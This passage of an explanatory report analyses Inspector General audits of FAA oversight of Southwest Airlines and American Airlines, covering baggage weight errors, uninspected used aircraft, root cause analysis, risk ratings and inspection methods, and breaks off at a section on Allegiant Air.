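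Southwest and the FAA then agreed that the airline would check 25 percent of its daily flights, investigate any discrepancy of more than 300 pounds, and report any of more than 1,500 pounds through the disclosure program. At 30 pounds per checked bag, those thresholds equal 10 bags and 50 bags.

The 1,500-pound figure came from Southwest. FAA regulations require accurate weight and balance data, but according to the OIG, the agency had not defined "accurate". Southwest submitted an analysis concluding that errors below 1,500 pounds did not harm safety. A December 2020 Senate Commerce Committee report on the FAA, based largely on whistleblowers' accounts, described a three-month effort by the airline to have "accurate" redefined as within 1,500 pounds. Some local FAA managers supported the idea, an inspector named Jeffrey Rees objected, and FAA headquarters eventually rejected it. But the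 FAA used Southwest's analysis to decide which errors the airline had to report, so Southwest did not have to report an error of 1,200 pounds, for example.

Southwest was supposed to investigate errors between 300 and 1,500 pounds itself, but inspectors didn't check that it had. The OIG counted more than 4,000 errors of 300 pounds or more from March 2018 to July 2019, though the monthly number was falling. Southwest reported between 7 and 24 errors a month above 1,500 pounds, so at least nine in ten of the 4,000 were below the reporting threshold. The largest errors ranged from just under 3,000 pounds to nearly 7,000.

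These counts are hard to turn into a rate because the OIG did not say how many flights Southwest had checked. If the errors came only from the quarter of flights in the airline's own checks, the total for all flights was probably several times higher. The Senate committee reported that 78 percent of the checked flights were out of compliance, but it counted any difference between actual and recorded weight as a violation. An airline that loads bags by hand is unlikely to achieve zero error, so some tolerance is reasonable. The FAA can formally grant one through an exemption if the Administrator finds that it is in the public interest and provides an equivalent level of safety, but Southwest got its tolerance without that finding.

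### Repeated disclosures and no enforcement

Inspectors kept accepting disclosures from Southwest although the errors had not stopped, and they let the airline group repeated events under a single disclosure. The principal inspector considered this acceptable because the airline had justified the errors as low risk, and added that it would limit the office's administrative burden. However, the program's conditions require the airline to end a violation regardless of its risk.

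The FAA also gave Southwest several extensions to find the root cause, and then more time to correct it, although the principal inspector did not believe the airline had found the true cause. FAA managers said finding it was the carrier's job and inspectors should stay out of it, but FAA guidance requires inspectors to work with the airline on it. The FAA eventually closed its investigation without enforcement action, and the OIG found the errors continuing nearly two years after the agency first identified them.

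In its reply to the OIG, the FAA said the problems at Southwest rarely involved a baggage miscount that significantly affected an airplane's loading. It had closed the enforcement case because Southwest had disclosed the violation, and then pursued the matter as a compliance action. It also pointed out that inspectors from its Alaska Airlines office had independently evaluated the program in July 2018, judged the approach appropriate and found that Southwest's actions had brought improvement. That evaluation came only a few months into the plan, and the errors continued for another year.

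The FAA did propose a $3.92 million penalty against Southwest in January 2020, but for a different weight problem. In 2018, the airline had flown 44 aircraft on a total of 21,505 flights using incorrect empty weights. Southwest blamed a data transfer between computer systems and said it had found, reported and fixed the error within weeks. According to the Department of Transportation (2022), Southwest paid $200,000 in 2021, and the FAA deferred the rest because of the airline's corrections.

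### The 88 used aircraft

Between 2014 and 2018, Southwest acquired 88 used aircraft, most of them from foreign airlines. Before a foreign-operated aircraft can carry passengers in the United States, its owner must certify that it is airworthy and that its records are in order, and a repair station, airline or mechanic must inspect it. The FAA then checks the records and the aircraft and issues an airworthiness certificate. It leaves most of this work to designees, private inspectors who act on its behalf.

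The FAA told the auditors that the whole process normally takes three to four weeks per aircraft. Designees approved 71 of the 88 aircraft on the same day as the repair station's inspection. They told the auditors that they had worked from Southwest's summaries to meet the airline's timelines. Same-day approval might have been harmless if they had studied the records beforehand.

Southwest had in turn hired a contractor to check that the aircraft met US requirements, according to *Southwest Airlines Airworthiness Concerns* (Foushee, 2019), an urgent memo from the director of the FAA's internal audit office. When the aircraft received their certificates, Southwest had not had all the maintenance records translated into English. The FAA was therefore relying on designees, who relied on the airline, which relied on the contractor, and the contractor had missed hundreds of repairs.

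FAA inspectors began to find discrepancies in December 2017, and Southwest agreed to a two-year plan to verify the aircraft. In November 2018 it visually inspected 32 of them overnight and reported no discrepancies. This was a weak test because, according to Foushee, it covered only signs of one type of repair. In December 2018 Southwest finished reviewing the paper records of the whole group and found 360 major repairs that it had not known about.

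The FAA nevertheless let Southwest keep flying the aircraft during full physical inspections, which the airline had until July 2020 to finish. By 4 October 2019, Southwest had inspected 39 aircraft and found that 24 of them (62 percent) had undocumented, nonconforming or unverifiable repairs. Some of the faulty repairs were to the fuselage skin and others to vapor barriers, which keep fuel and fumes out of the cabin and cargo hold.

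### Rating repairs that no one had found

The OIG briefed the FAA on 24 October 2019. The same day, Foushee urged the FAA Administrator to suspend or revoke the certificates of the 49 uninspected aircraft, and called any claim that the certificates were valid "nonsensical". The FAA instead asked Southwest for another risk assessment. The Senate Commerce Committee reported that the local FAA manager gave the airline two business days to work out whether the problems in the first 39 aircraft would recur in the other 49. Southwest replied on 31 October that the risk was low, and brought the inspection deadline forward to 31 January 2020.

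It's hard to see how anyone could have supported that rating in two days. The FAA held that an improper major repair could cause a catastrophic event, so the risk could be low only if such an event was very unlikely. The best evidence on whether another aircraft had a bad repair was the result so far, 24 out of 39. Southwest had some evidence on whether a bad repair would fail, because the FAA had told it to search each aircraft's history for hard landings, tail strikes and signs of fatigue. But this was indirect evidence about repairs whose location and quality no one knew.

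Southwest's completed physical inspections found 182 more major repairs that needed work, on 52 of the 88 aircraft, according to the Senate committee. If the committee counted aircraft as the OIG did, 28 of the 49 in question did not comply, a rate close to that in the first group. Southwest may still have been right that the repairs would hold until it inspected them. But the FAA accepted the low-risk rating without testing it, and the regulations required the aircraft to conform regardless of the risk. Robert Blisset, then the FAA's supervisory principal maintenance inspector for Southwest, wrote in an email that he could find no order, guidance, policy or regulation that authorized him to let an airline deviate from such requirements.

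### The 150,000 flights and 17.2 million passengers

According to the audit, Southwest made more than 150,000 flights on aircraft that did not meet US standards, putting as many as 17.2 million passengers at risk. The auditors calculated these figures from flight and passenger data published by the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, another part of the Transportation Department. The figures end at 30 April 2019 because the auditors had no later data.

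The OIG was inconsistent about which aircraft these figures cover. It attributed the flights to the 24 aircraft with confirmed defects in its findings, but when describing its methods, it said it had extracted all flights by the 88 aircraft before Southwest completed their physical inspections.

A rough calculation suggests that the 150,000 flights are more likely the total for 24 aircraft than for 88. Among 24 aircraft, they average 6,250 each, or about three and a half years of flying at an assumed five flights a day, compared with about 1,700 each, or 11 months, among 88. Designees approved the aircraft between 2014 and 2018, so many of the 88 had probably flown for much longer than 11 months by April 2019. The auditors may have extracted the records of all 88 and then counted only the flights of the 24.

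If so, every flight counted was on an aircraft with a known defect, whereas a total for all 88 would include many flights on sound aircraft. Either way, the 17.2 million is a count of trips, so someone who flew ten times counts as ten passengers. The OIG did not estimate how likely any passenger was to be harmed.

### Risk assessments that inspectors did not read

The FAA had given inspectors no guidance on how to evaluate an airline's risk assessments. Senior FAA managers told the auditors that the agency had rushed SMS training and implementation to meet the regulatory deadlines, and that the staff overseeing Southwest were not prepared to oversee its SMS when the FAA accepted it. Before the rule took effect, JetBlue and others had raised the need for inspector training. The manager of the FAA's SMS program office said the office didn't want inspectors to see SMS as a stand-alone program.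 That position has some merit, since hazards arise in maintenance, training and flying rather than in a separate SMS department, but it left no one with a clear duty to read the assessments.

The FAA had begun to require airlines to train pilots to recover from events such as full stalls and bounced landings. The FAA manager responsible for airline training called this the biggest change to pilot training in decades. Inspectors approved Southwest's new program without asking for the risk assessment that the SMS rule required, so they didn't know that Southwest hadn't done one.

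An assessment might have addressed a concern that Rees later took to the Senate committee. The FAA recommended that a small group of expert pilots learn the new material first, with four hours in a simulator for each expert, and then teach it to the others. Rees alleged that Southwest used all 400 of its training pilots and put three into each four-hour session.

In another case, a Southwest flight with 146 passengers tried three times to land in gusting winds at Bradley International Airport in Connecticut in February 2019. It struck the runway on the first attempt, damaging both wings. After investigating, the FAA recommended that Southwest consider including gusts in all its wind limits. The agency did not know that the airline's own risk assessment had concluded that factors such as gusts and wind shear were not hazards.

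### Safety culture and the Hawaii approval

The FAA uses "safety culture" to mean what people in an organization value and how they behave when safety conflicts with other aims, such as saving money. Twenty-eight of the 46 FAA oversight staff the auditors interviewed raised concerns about the culture at Southwest. One said of its management, "If it costs money, they won't do it." Others described the airline as arrogant, or said that it bypassed the local office and went to FAA headquarters when it disagreed with inspectors.

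These interviews are fairly weak evidence about the airline, because the auditors did not describe the 46 as a random sample and relations between the local office and Southwest were bad. The interviews are better evidence about the FAA, where a majority of those interviewed, including senior managers, had a serious worry and no official way to act on it. The agency had no guidance on evaluating an airline's culture or considering it in oversight decisions, though it later worked on some.

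This mattered when Southwest applied to fly to Hawaii. Such flights need special approval because they go far from any airport where a twin-engine airplane could land in an emergency. FAA managers told the auditors that they could not consider concerns about culture because the airline otherwise met the technical requirements. Their position had some logic, since an airline could reasonably challenge a refusal based on inspectors' impressions, but it meant that the FAA approved a major expansion without addressing doubts that its own executives shared.

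### The replies of Southwest and the FAA

Southwest said it "adamantly" disagreed with what it called unsubstantiated references to its safety culture, in a statement printed in Fronteras Desk's *FAA Inspector General Issues Report Critical Of FAA, Southwest Airlines*. It also called the hotline complaint unsubstantiated. On the two main cases, it mostly pointed to progress, saying it had issued more than 3,400 baggage scanners, was scanning over two million bags a week, and had finished inspecting 80 of the 88 aircraft, with the other eight in maintenance.

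The airline's unions sided with the OIG. Bret Oestreich, head of the mechanics' union, said workers were often penalized for reporting problems with planes, according to AviationPros' *'Parallels with Boeing's Situation'* (2020). The union and the airline had been in a bitter labor dispute the year before, so neither was a neutral source.

The FAA agreed with all 11 recommendations. It conceded that its Southwest office "did not perform in accordance with existing guidance" when it let the 88 aircraft enter service. Since April 2018, the FAA had taken part in checking every aircraft Southwest added, and in June 2019 it had installed new leaders in the office. It set deadlines in 2020 for ten of the recommendations and a deadline of 30 September 2021 for the other, which was to write guidance on evaluating airlines' risk assessments. In December 2020, the OIG's web page for the audit showed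 a closing date for only one recommendation.

The FAA's promised measures included retraining its Southwest office on voluntary disclosures. The Senate Commerce Committee reported that during this training, an FAA division manager suggested that inspectors could let an airline continue flights that violated the rules if they saw no safety risk. The instructor corrected the manager, but a deputy director in the room sided with the manager.

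The evidence on baggage is more encouraging. According to the Department of Transportation, Southwest's error rate had stayed below 0.5 percent since September 2020, and the OIG checked the data before closing its recommendation. The department did not say how large a discrepancy counted as an error, so this rate can't be reliably compared with the Senate committee's 78 percent.

### The whistleblower inquiry

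In April 2020, the US Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles disclosures by federal employees, sent the Transportation Department eight allegations from four whistleblowers. The FAA's internal audit office, which Foushee had led at the time of the memo, reported on most of the allegations two years later. The OIG investigated the Hawaii allegation separately.

| Allegation against the FAA | Finding in 2022 |
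|---|---|
| Mishandled the Bradley landing accident | Substantiated |
| Mishandled events at Burbank and Philadelphia | Substantiated |
| Helped Southwest hide pilot errors in a voluntary reporting program | Partly substantiated |
| Mishandled the Hawaii approval | Not substantiated |
| Tolerated incorrect weight and balance data | Substantiated |
| Ignored pressure on mechanics to sign off unfinished work | Not substantiated |
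| Failed to intervene over the 88 used aircraft | Substantiated |
| Mismanaged its Southwest office | Substantiated |

The inquiry mostly restated the OIG's audit findings on weight and balance and the used aircraft, so it adds little independent confirmation of them. But it produced new evidence about the reporting program, in which a committee of airline, union and FAA representatives decides whether to accept employees' reports of their own errors. The committee accepted reports on the Bradley, Burbank and Philadelphia events without waiting for the results of official investigations. Witnesses said that the airline and union members sometimes delayed difficult cases until a more lenient FAA representative was available. The investigators could not establish that FAA officials had systematically conspired to hide serious events.

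The OIG did not substantiate two of the allegations. The one about mechanics was very general, and investigators could not get specific incidents from mechanics or inspectors, so the finding doesn't rule it out. The OIG investigated the Hawaii allegation more thoroughly, communicating with 34 FAA officials. Some inspectors had felt pressure to finish, but most witnesses said that Southwest was ready and that the FAA had held it to the usual standard. The OIG did not revisit whether concerns about safety culture should have counted.

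Whistleblowers had also claimed that Southwest influenced the OIG to remove or play down safety concerns in the 2020 audit. The Office of Special Counsel (2022) told the President that the department did not substantiate this claim. By July 2022 the FAA had chosen an outside firm to assess the working climate in its Southwest office, where the management team had changed 16 times since June 2019.

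## American Airlines, 2021: untested explanations and three inspections with different results

At American Airlines, the OIG drew a random sample of maintenance violations and examined the explanation FAA inspectors had accepted for each one, whereas at Southwest it had followed a few serious problems in depth. It published the results in October 2021 in *FAA Lacks Effective Oversight Controls To Determine Whether American Airlines Appropriately Identifies* (report AV2022004). By then, FAA inspectors had examined American's SMS three times in about 14 months. One inspector found a single problem, a second review found none, and a team of six found 27.

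### How the OIG came to audit American

In June 2016, Peter DeFazio and Rick Larsen, the senior Democrats on the House transportation committee and its aviation subcommittee, asked the OIG to examine the FAA's oversight of airline maintenance. Their letter singled out Allegiant Air and American. The OIG first planned to cover the whole industry but narrowed the review to those two airlines, a change that the Flight Safety Foundation attributed to a *60 Minutes* report about Allegiant. The OIG instead cited the FAA's move from enforcement toward cooperation, Allegiant's continuing maintenance problems, and a lawsuit by American's mechanics over alleged pressure to take shortcuts on repairs. The auditors reviewed the FAA's oversight of American from November 2019 to August 2021.

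American had not had a fatal accident in nearly two decades. It operated almost 900 aircraft and employed about 9,000 mechanics and aircraft inspectors. About 60 FAA inspectors in Texas and Pennsylvania oversaw the airline, one for every 150 of those employees, so the FAA could not have investigated every violation itself.

The FAA's shift from enforcement actions to compliance actions is clear in American's record. According to the OIG, the FAA took 572 enforcement actions against the airline between 2010 and 2015, then 310 enforcement actions and 516 compliance actions between 2015 and 2020. The total number of actions rose, but about six in ten of the later ones depended on the airline to explain what had gone wrong and propose a correction.

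### What inspectors accepted as a root cause

The OIG randomly selected 60 closed cases from the 516 compliance actions. These cases covered 185 violations. For each violation, the OIG checked whether American had considered the root cause and not only the mistake itself.

| Root cause in American's response | Violations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | 121 | 65% |
| None, or a restatement of what had happened | 50 | 27% |
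| Thorough investigation, but underlying cause not stated explicitly | 14 | 8% |
| Total | 185 | 100% |

The OIG judged the first two groups inadequate, a total of 171 out of 185, or 92 percent. FAA inspectors had accepted all of them.

Because the sample was random, the result can be generalized to American's closed compliance actions as a whole, unlike the findings from the hand-picked cases at Southwest, which applied only to those cases. The OIG published no margin of error, but it is probably less than ten percentage points, given the 60 cases and the lopsided result. The figure can't be extended to other airlines.

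In one of the 50 violations with no identified cause, the FAA told American in 2016 about aircraft parts lying on a paper recycling bin and on top of lockers in an administrative building. The parts had no tags to show whether they were usable, so a mechanic could have installed a defective one. American replied that the parts had been on the recycling bin and that it couldn't determine why. Without knowing how the parts had left the controlled store untagged, the airline could only deal with those particular parts.

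American handled a violation involving tires much better. Mechanics had been recording pressures above the maximum in tires that were still hot. The airline investigated and found that the maintenance manual didn't clearly say that a hot tire may exceed the normal maximum operating pressure. Knowing this, American could clarify the manual for every mechanic who used it. If it had blamed the mechanics, it might have retrained them from the same unclear manual.

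(It isn't obvious where the tire case belongs in the table. The OIG credited American with identifying its root cause, yet described all 14 of the better investigations as ones in which the airline had not explicitly stated the cause.)

Most of the inadequate explanations blamed human error. In September 2019, the FAA found that mechanics had overlooked a step on a task card for passenger cabin doors, and American answered that "the Root Cause was complacency of the Supervisor". In January 2018, a mechanic signed off every step on a card for fuselage repairs, including steps that didn't apply. American reported that the mechanic could not explain the error, and the FAA didn't ask for a further explanation. The auditors also included violations in this group if American's only explanation was that it had "coached and counseled" the employee.

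### How far the 92 percent depends on the OIG's standard

The OIG held that human error is never a true root cause, because an investigator should go on to ask why the person erred. It cited similar practice in health care and TapRooT, a commercial method for root cause analysis that treats human error as probably only a "causal factor". It also cited the FAA's own guidance, but the FAA added this rule in October 2020. The sampled violations ran from March 2016 to March 2020, so the rule came about seven months after the last one. The OIG gave both dates, but a reader of the summary could easily miss their order. Broderick wrote in the trade press article *Inspector General Audit Finds FAA Inspection Shortcomings* that American had cited human factors "even though" FAA guidance told airlines to dig deeper.

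An inspector in 2017 had some reason to accept a mistake as an explanation. *N 8900.323* (2015), the FAA's notice on its new compliance policy, listed "simple mistakes" among the sources of violations. But the same passage also called for root cause analysis and for corrections that are "documented and verified to ensure effectiveness". In July 2020, before the new rule, an FAA web page described the inspectors' procedure as a way to identify the root causes of a violation. So inspectors had long had a duty to look for a cause, but they had no explicit instruction to reject human error as the answer.

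The two groups of inadequate explanations should therefore be weighed differently. Fifty violations, 27 percent of the sample, had no cause listed, which is inadequate under any reading of the policy. The explanations for another 121 cited human error, and they fall short under a standard that was common in the industry but that the FAA had not yet written down for its inspectors. A cautious estimate of the failure rate might be at least a quarter, and around nine in ten by good professional practice.

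Even the lower figure may be slightly inaccurate, because some of the 50 may have had a cause that nobody recorded. American told the auditors that it had analyzed root causes and discussed them with inspectors orally, and the FAA didn't require anything in writing in the early years of the policy. When the auditors asked for documentation of these discussions, neither the FAA nor American could produce any. The local FAA office said it began requiring written causes in mid-2018, but according to the OIG, many of these were inadequate and inspectors still accepted them. The OIG did not divide the 171 violations into those before and after that change, which would have shown how much of the problem was missing paperwork.

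The standard itself can also fairly be criticized, because an investigator can always ask "why" once more, and some errors really are lapses by a competent person on an ordinary day. In its current guidance, the FAA says that removing a causal factor "does not with certainty prevent recurrence", which implies that removing a root cause does. If that is taken literally, almost nothing would qualify as a root cause at an airline with 9,000 mechanics. A more practical test is whether the explanation suggests a change that would also help the next mechanic. An investigator using this test would accept the unclear tire manual as an explanation, but not the supervisor's complacency.

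The OIG used "human factors" almost interchangeably with "human error", but human factors is a scientific discipline that studies how people interact with their tools, tasks and surroundings. It often supplies the deeper explanation that the OIG wanted. The Flight Safety Foundation gave the example of a sightseeing helicopter that crashed near Las Vegas in December 2011, killing all five people aboard. Mechanics had not followed the guidance on reusing a self-locking nut and had fitted a safety pin badly or not at all. The National Transportation Safety Board also found that the mechanic and the inspector were fatigued and that the task steps were not clearly laid out. Fatigue is a human factor that an operator can address by changing shifts, but the operator can do less about an explanation like "failed to follow procedures".

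### Repeated violations and the reasons inspectors gave

Record-keeping errors, such as failing to document a required maintenance step, appeared in 29 of the 60 compliance actions over five years. The OIG said American probably repeated these errors because it stopped investigating once it had found someone to blame.

That is plausible, but the audit doesn't prove it. American completes an enormous number of task cards, and a missing signature is one of the easiest violations for an inspector to spot, so some would turn up every year even with excellent root cause analysis. The OIG had no comparison airline, and only 14 of the sampled violations had received a good investigation, too few to test whether well-investigated violations recurred less often. Still, nearly half of the cases involved the same kind of mistake, which makes it hard to treat each error as a separate personal failing.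 An inspector who sees that pattern should at least ask about the design of the cards, the time allowed to complete them and the training.

The OIG attributed the inspectors' acceptance mainly to poor training. Of the 18 maintenance inspectors it interviewed about this, five had no training in root cause analysis. The other 13 had some, such as a two-hour computer course, but six of them said it wasn't detailed enough to let them judge whether a correction would address the cause.

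Familiarity with the airline may also have contributed. Travel Weekly's *FAA oversight criticized agrees to resolve the issue* described an earlier OIG audit of the FAA's relationship with American. In March 2017, a supervisor had raised concerns that an inspector based in Irving, Texas, lacked objectivity, and the FAA took four months to reassign the inspector. When American's pilots' union complained in writing, the FAA forwarded the letter to the subject of the complaint for a reply. This case concerned one inspector and doesn't show that the maintenance staff were too close to the airline. The 2021 audit didn't examine whether they were, and more training wouldn't fix the problem if they were.

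### Cases closed before the corrections

American proposed 394 corrections for the 185 violations, and inspectors accepted all of them. The OIG found that in 20 instances (5 percent), inspectors had closed the matter before the airline could have made the correction.

In 2018, an inspector opened a compliance action over weaknesses in American's maintenance procedures and its program for calibrating tools. American sent a plan with 19 corrections. The inspector approved the plan, closed the case and recorded that the FAA had validated the corrections, although American's response showed that eight would take up to five and a half more months. In another case, concerning incorrectly signed work cards, the FAA closed the file one day after American replied. The FAA told the airline by letter that it had "verified" the agreed fixes, although one wasn't due for another month.

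FAA guidance at the time allowed inspectors to close a compliance action early if they kept a follow-up inspection open in a separate database until they had checked the correction. This is sensible for complex corrections, but it works only if someone can find the follow-up. Inspectors hadn't clearly linked the two records, and when auditors asked, the inspectors couldn't tell from the database whether the follow-up inspections had taken place.

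The missing links are a bigger problem than the 20 early closures. The OIG found those 20 by comparing dates, which catches only corrections dated after the FAA's closing letter. The dates for the other 374 didn't conflict, but that doesn't show that an inspector checked the corrections. An airline also has less reason to finish its corrections after it receives a letter saying the FAA has verified them.

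The FAA already had a stricter rule in a similar program, the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, which Southwest had used for its baggage errors. Under that program, inspectors must validate a correction before they close the disclosure. *How to Document Regulatory Compliance Actions and Enforcement Actions in SAS* (2022), a notice the FAA issued in June, brought the rules for compliance actions closer to this standard. Inspectors must link all related records, from the discovery of the violation to the validation of the correction, "to tell the whole story". The principal inspector must keep the item open until the correction has proved effective.

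In the same notice, the FAA described a newer gap in its records. After a software change in October 2020, some staff had recorded compliance and enforcement actions only as tasks on an office workload list, without the formal record that policy required. The FAA removed those options from the menu in January 2021. It set the notice to be cancelled in June 2023 and intended to move the instructions into the software and the permanent handbook.

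### How American rated its violations

American must use its SMS to rate the risk of each maintenance violation and tell the FAA which controls failed and what could have followed. For the same 60 compliance actions, the OIG counted 193 findings with a risk rating (it didn't explain why this differs from the 185 violations). American had rated 141 of them, or 73 percent, as "low" or "very low". The OIG printed three examples:

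| Violation | Outcome American gave if it had continued | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic did not inspect for bird strike damage | The aircraft departed without the task being done | Low |
| Mechanic did not check an engine for leaks | The task card would still lack a signature stamp | Very low |
| Mechanic recorded tire pressure checks without using a gauge | The airline would not have tracked its calibrated gauges properly | Very low |

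A missing stamp is a very low risk, but skipping a leak check could let an airplane take off with a leaking engine. A bird strike can damage an engine or a control surface, and an underinflated tire can overheat and burst. In each example, American described only the effect on the task or its paperwork, not the possible harm to the airplane. If an airline names a trivial effect, the risk rating will be low however carefully it fills in the rest of the matrix.

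Many maintenance violations are minor, and a skipped leak check on a sound engine does no damage, so the 73 percent alone doesn't show that findings were underrated. The auditors didn't rate the 193 findings again, so no one knows how many ratings were wrong. They criticized the FAA for not knowing either, because its inspectors had not evaluated whether the ratings were adequate. Inspectors told the auditors that their SMS training was a high-level overview that didn't cover how to review an SMS.

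### The emergency slide and the choice of category

American flew one aircraft for 877 days with an emergency evacuation slide that did not work. When it reported the violation, it had to choose a severity category before it could rate the risk.

American's SMS listed 14 such categories, but the airline used only five: accident or incident, injury to an employee or customer, operational event, security, and systems or processes. An airline official told the OIG that these were the only categories on its matrix that could lead to an accident, an incident or an injury. The airline rarely used "airworthiness" or "regulatory", and staff needed management approval to choose the latter. The FAA said that either category could have produced higher ratings.

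| | Category American chose | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Accident or incident | Airworthiness |
| Risk rating | Moderate | Possibly serious |
| Who had to approve the plan to reduce the risk | A director | A vice president or someone more senior |

A "serious" rating would have required American to put in place a different set of corrections and controls.

The OIG did not print American's matrix, but the illustrative matrix in the first section suggests how even "accident or incident" could give the milder result. If the effect is that passengers can't escape a burning airplane, the severity is catastrophic, but evacuations are so rare that the likelihood is improbable, and the risk is medium. If the effect is that the airline flies an aircraft that isn't airworthy, someone might call the severity only "major", but it happened on every flight for 877 days, so the likelihood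 is frequent and the risk is high.

American's assessment considered only the chance that the slide would be needed in an evacuation, which was just part of the hazard. Something in the airline's maintenance or record-keeping had also failed to catch the broken slide for more than two years, and the same weakness could affect other equipment. American's approach has some logic, because its five categories mostly measure harm to people or disruption to flights, and breaking a rule isn't in itself a harm. The FAA's local office accepted American's response and closed the case.

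### Three inspections of the same safety management system

The slide came up again when a team of FAA inspectors examined American's SMS. The OIG compared the team's results with those of two other recent inspections.

| | January 2020 | October–December 2020 | October 2020–March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Routine | Ordered by FAA headquarters | Routine |
| Inspectors | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Questions | 21 | 6 | The same 21 as in January |
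| Method | Standard checklist | Short special checklist, no new data collection | Standard checklist with a workaround |
| Result | Finding on 1 question | No findings | Findings on 19 questions, 27 in all |

For the headquarters review, the FAA told its offices for all major airlines to assess the overall effectiveness of each airline's SMS by answering six broad questions about whether the airline had made progress since the system began. American's principal inspector had nothing to report, although colleagues were already examining the same system and would report 27 problems. Both findings could be accurate, because a safety system can improve for years and still have serious faults. But headquarters couldn't learn about those faults from the review, because it asked inspectors for a general opinion without asking them to collect evidence.

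In January, the lone inspector had used the FAA's ordinary data collection tool for an SMS. Inspectors told the OIG that the tool's wording did not let them get into the necessary detail, since most questions concerned whether managers had enough authority and whether processes were in place. One question asked whether the airline had used its "process measurement(s)" to judge how well its accountable executive process was performing and, if necessary, to take corrective action. The FAA defines a process measurement as a method for monitoring what a process produces and identifying problems. An inspector could therefore ask American for its measurements, see that the accountable executive's staff had reviewed them, and truthfully answer "yes" without establishing whether the measurements had detected an aircraft flying for 877 days with a broken slide.

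The team used the question differently, describing two cases of aircraft that had flown while unairworthy, although the question hadn't asked for examples. More generally, the inspectors sampled compliance actions and voluntary disclosures that the local office had already approved, and examined how American had handled each one in its SMS. This let them check whether the airline had identified a hazard and assessed the risk, whether the category made sense, and whether anyone had confirmed that the correction worked.

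American often couldn't show that it had assessed risks or confirmed that its fixes worked. One aircraft flew 1,002 cycles (a cycle is one takeoff and landing) with an engine that had missing bushings and an improperly installed mount strut, and American had no risk assessment for it. Another aircraft carried paying passengers on two flights with unresolved mechanical defects, and American had no documentation that it had identified the risk. For some voluntarily reported events, the airline couldn't provide data to show that it had validated its corrections. In one file, the "primary cause" in American's records didn't match the root cause it had given the FAA for the same event, so at least one of the two explanations was incomplete or wrong.

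The team concluded that American's responses lacked enough detail to justify their root causes, corrections and risk controls, which raised the question of why the team's own office had closed those cases. This strongly supports the OIG's argument because it comes from FAA inspectors who knew the airline and had no obvious reason to embarrass their colleagues. Some of the 27 findings instead concerned maintenance manuals and training.

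### Team size and method

The OIG recommended regular team inspections. The Government Accountability Office gave some independent support for teams in *Aviation Safety* (2005), which said that they were generally more effective than individuals at identifying inspection activities. But that finding concerns deciding what to inspect, so it doesn't show that six inspectors find more than one when they carry out an inspection.

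The team at American had more people and used a different method, and the FAA gave both as reasons for the large number of findings. The comparison doesn't show how much each contributed, because no inspection changed only one of them. A single inspector who followed ten closed cases through the SMS might have found the slide, the engine and the mismatched causes, and six inspectors who answered the 21 questions as written might have agreed that American had all the right processes.

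The inspections differed in other ways too. The team's inspection lasted about six months and began after the pandemic had led American to retire more than 150 aircraft, a large change that could have strained its systems. The audit had also been under way since November 2019, and an office under audit may inspect more thoroughly than usual. Even so, the difference between findings on one question and on 19 is too large to dismiss, particularly because several of the faults were in old files that an inspector could have opened at any time.

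The distinction matters because inspectors are scarce. Six people are about a tenth of the FAA staff overseeing American. If most of the gain came from tracing real cases, the FAA could get much of it by changing one inspector's instructions. The FAA would have to add staff or do fewer inspections elsewhere if most of the gain came from dividing the system among specialists.

### The seven recommendations and the FAA's reply

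The OIG made seven recommendations, and the FAA agreed with five and partly agreed with two.

| | Recommendation | FAA's reply and target date | Status in October 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train inspectors in root cause analysis to industry standards | Agreed; begin by December 2022 | Resolved but open |
| 2 | Keep compliance actions linked to the inspections that validate corrections | Agreed; September 2022 | Resolved but open |
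| 3 | Require written root cause analyses that don't name human factors as the cause | Partly agreed; new guidance by December 2022 | Unresolved |
| 4 | Send no closing letter until corrections are complete and validated | Agreed; September 2022 | Resolved but open |
| 5 | Use teams to assess the SMS periodically | Agreed; change national evaluations by March 2022 | Unresolved |
| 6 | Train inspectors to evaluate airlines' risk assessments | Agreed; begin by December 2022 | Resolved but open |
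| 7 | Revise the SMS data collection tool | Partly agreed; new guidance by September 2022 | Unresolved |

The FAA objected on legal grounds to requiring written root cause analyses. It said it could ask an airline for a root cause during an investigation, but no specific law or regulation required the airline to provide one. The agency said it could still take enforcement action if an airline didn't address root causes effectively. The OIG replied that the FAA had long interpreted its powers more broadly under its rule on inspecting airlines and their records. The FAA's position also seems inconsistent with the practice of its office overseeing American, which said it had been requiring written root causes since mid-2018. Enforcement is also unlikely to deter an airline if inspectors accept whatever it sends, as they had with all 394 corrections.

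The OIG was willing to accept new guidance instead, provided it made clear that human factors should not count as a root cause. The FAA hadn't addressed that point. It may have been wise to hold back if the rule would also exclude fatigue or badly designed task cards as root causes, but the FAA didn't make that argument.

The FAA also thought that it didn't need to revise the data collection tool. It offered guidance saying that inspectors should not view the questions "as limiting" and showing how to use them for a thorough assessment. The team's inspection supports both sides. The six inspectors used the existing tool to find 27 problems, but they had to depart from the standard process to do it. The OIG asked how the FAA had decided that the tool needed no changes, since the FAA's own inspectors had said that it limited them.

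The FAA agreed in full with the recommendation on teams, but the OIG rejected its plan. The FAA proposed to add SMS questions to its National Certificate Holder Evaluation Program, under which national teams had evaluated airlines since 2005. The OIG replied that outside inspectors carry out these evaluations only once every five years, while local offices assess each airline's SMS annually. It wanted teams for the local assessments. The OIG didn't discuss the advantage that outside inspectors have no past decisions of their own to defend. The team at American still criticized its own office, but other offices might be less frank.

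The training recommendations partly repeated a still-open recommendation from the OIG's 2019 audit of Allegiant. The FAA said it would first complete an assessment of inspectors' skills, due in September 2022, and base any new training on that.

The FAA said publicly that it agreed with many of the recommendations and was acting on them, according to *FAA lacks effective oversight of American Airlines maintenance issues* (Shepardson, 2021). American said it planned to work with the FAA to improve its safety controls, in a statement printed in IMPO's *Watchdog Finds Flaws in FAA's American Airlines Oversight*. In *OIG Challenge* (2022), a plan for addressing the problems the OIG had raised, the FAA added that its internal reviews had already identified similar findings at American. The team inspection partly supports this, but it began almost a year after the auditors did, and the faults it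 found included cases that the same FAA office had already closed.

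## Allegiant Air, 2019, and SkyWest, 2025: violations that recurred

Nearly half of the compliance actions the OIG sampled at American involved record-keeping errors, but inspectors had handled them case by case. The OIG found the same practice at Allegiant Air, a low-cost airline whose engines kept failing, and at SkyWest, the largest US regional airline. It published the Allegiant audit in December 2019 and the SkyWest audit in July 2025, so comparing them gives a rough test of whether the changes the FAA promised in 2019 reached its inspectors.

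### Why the OIG chose Allegiant

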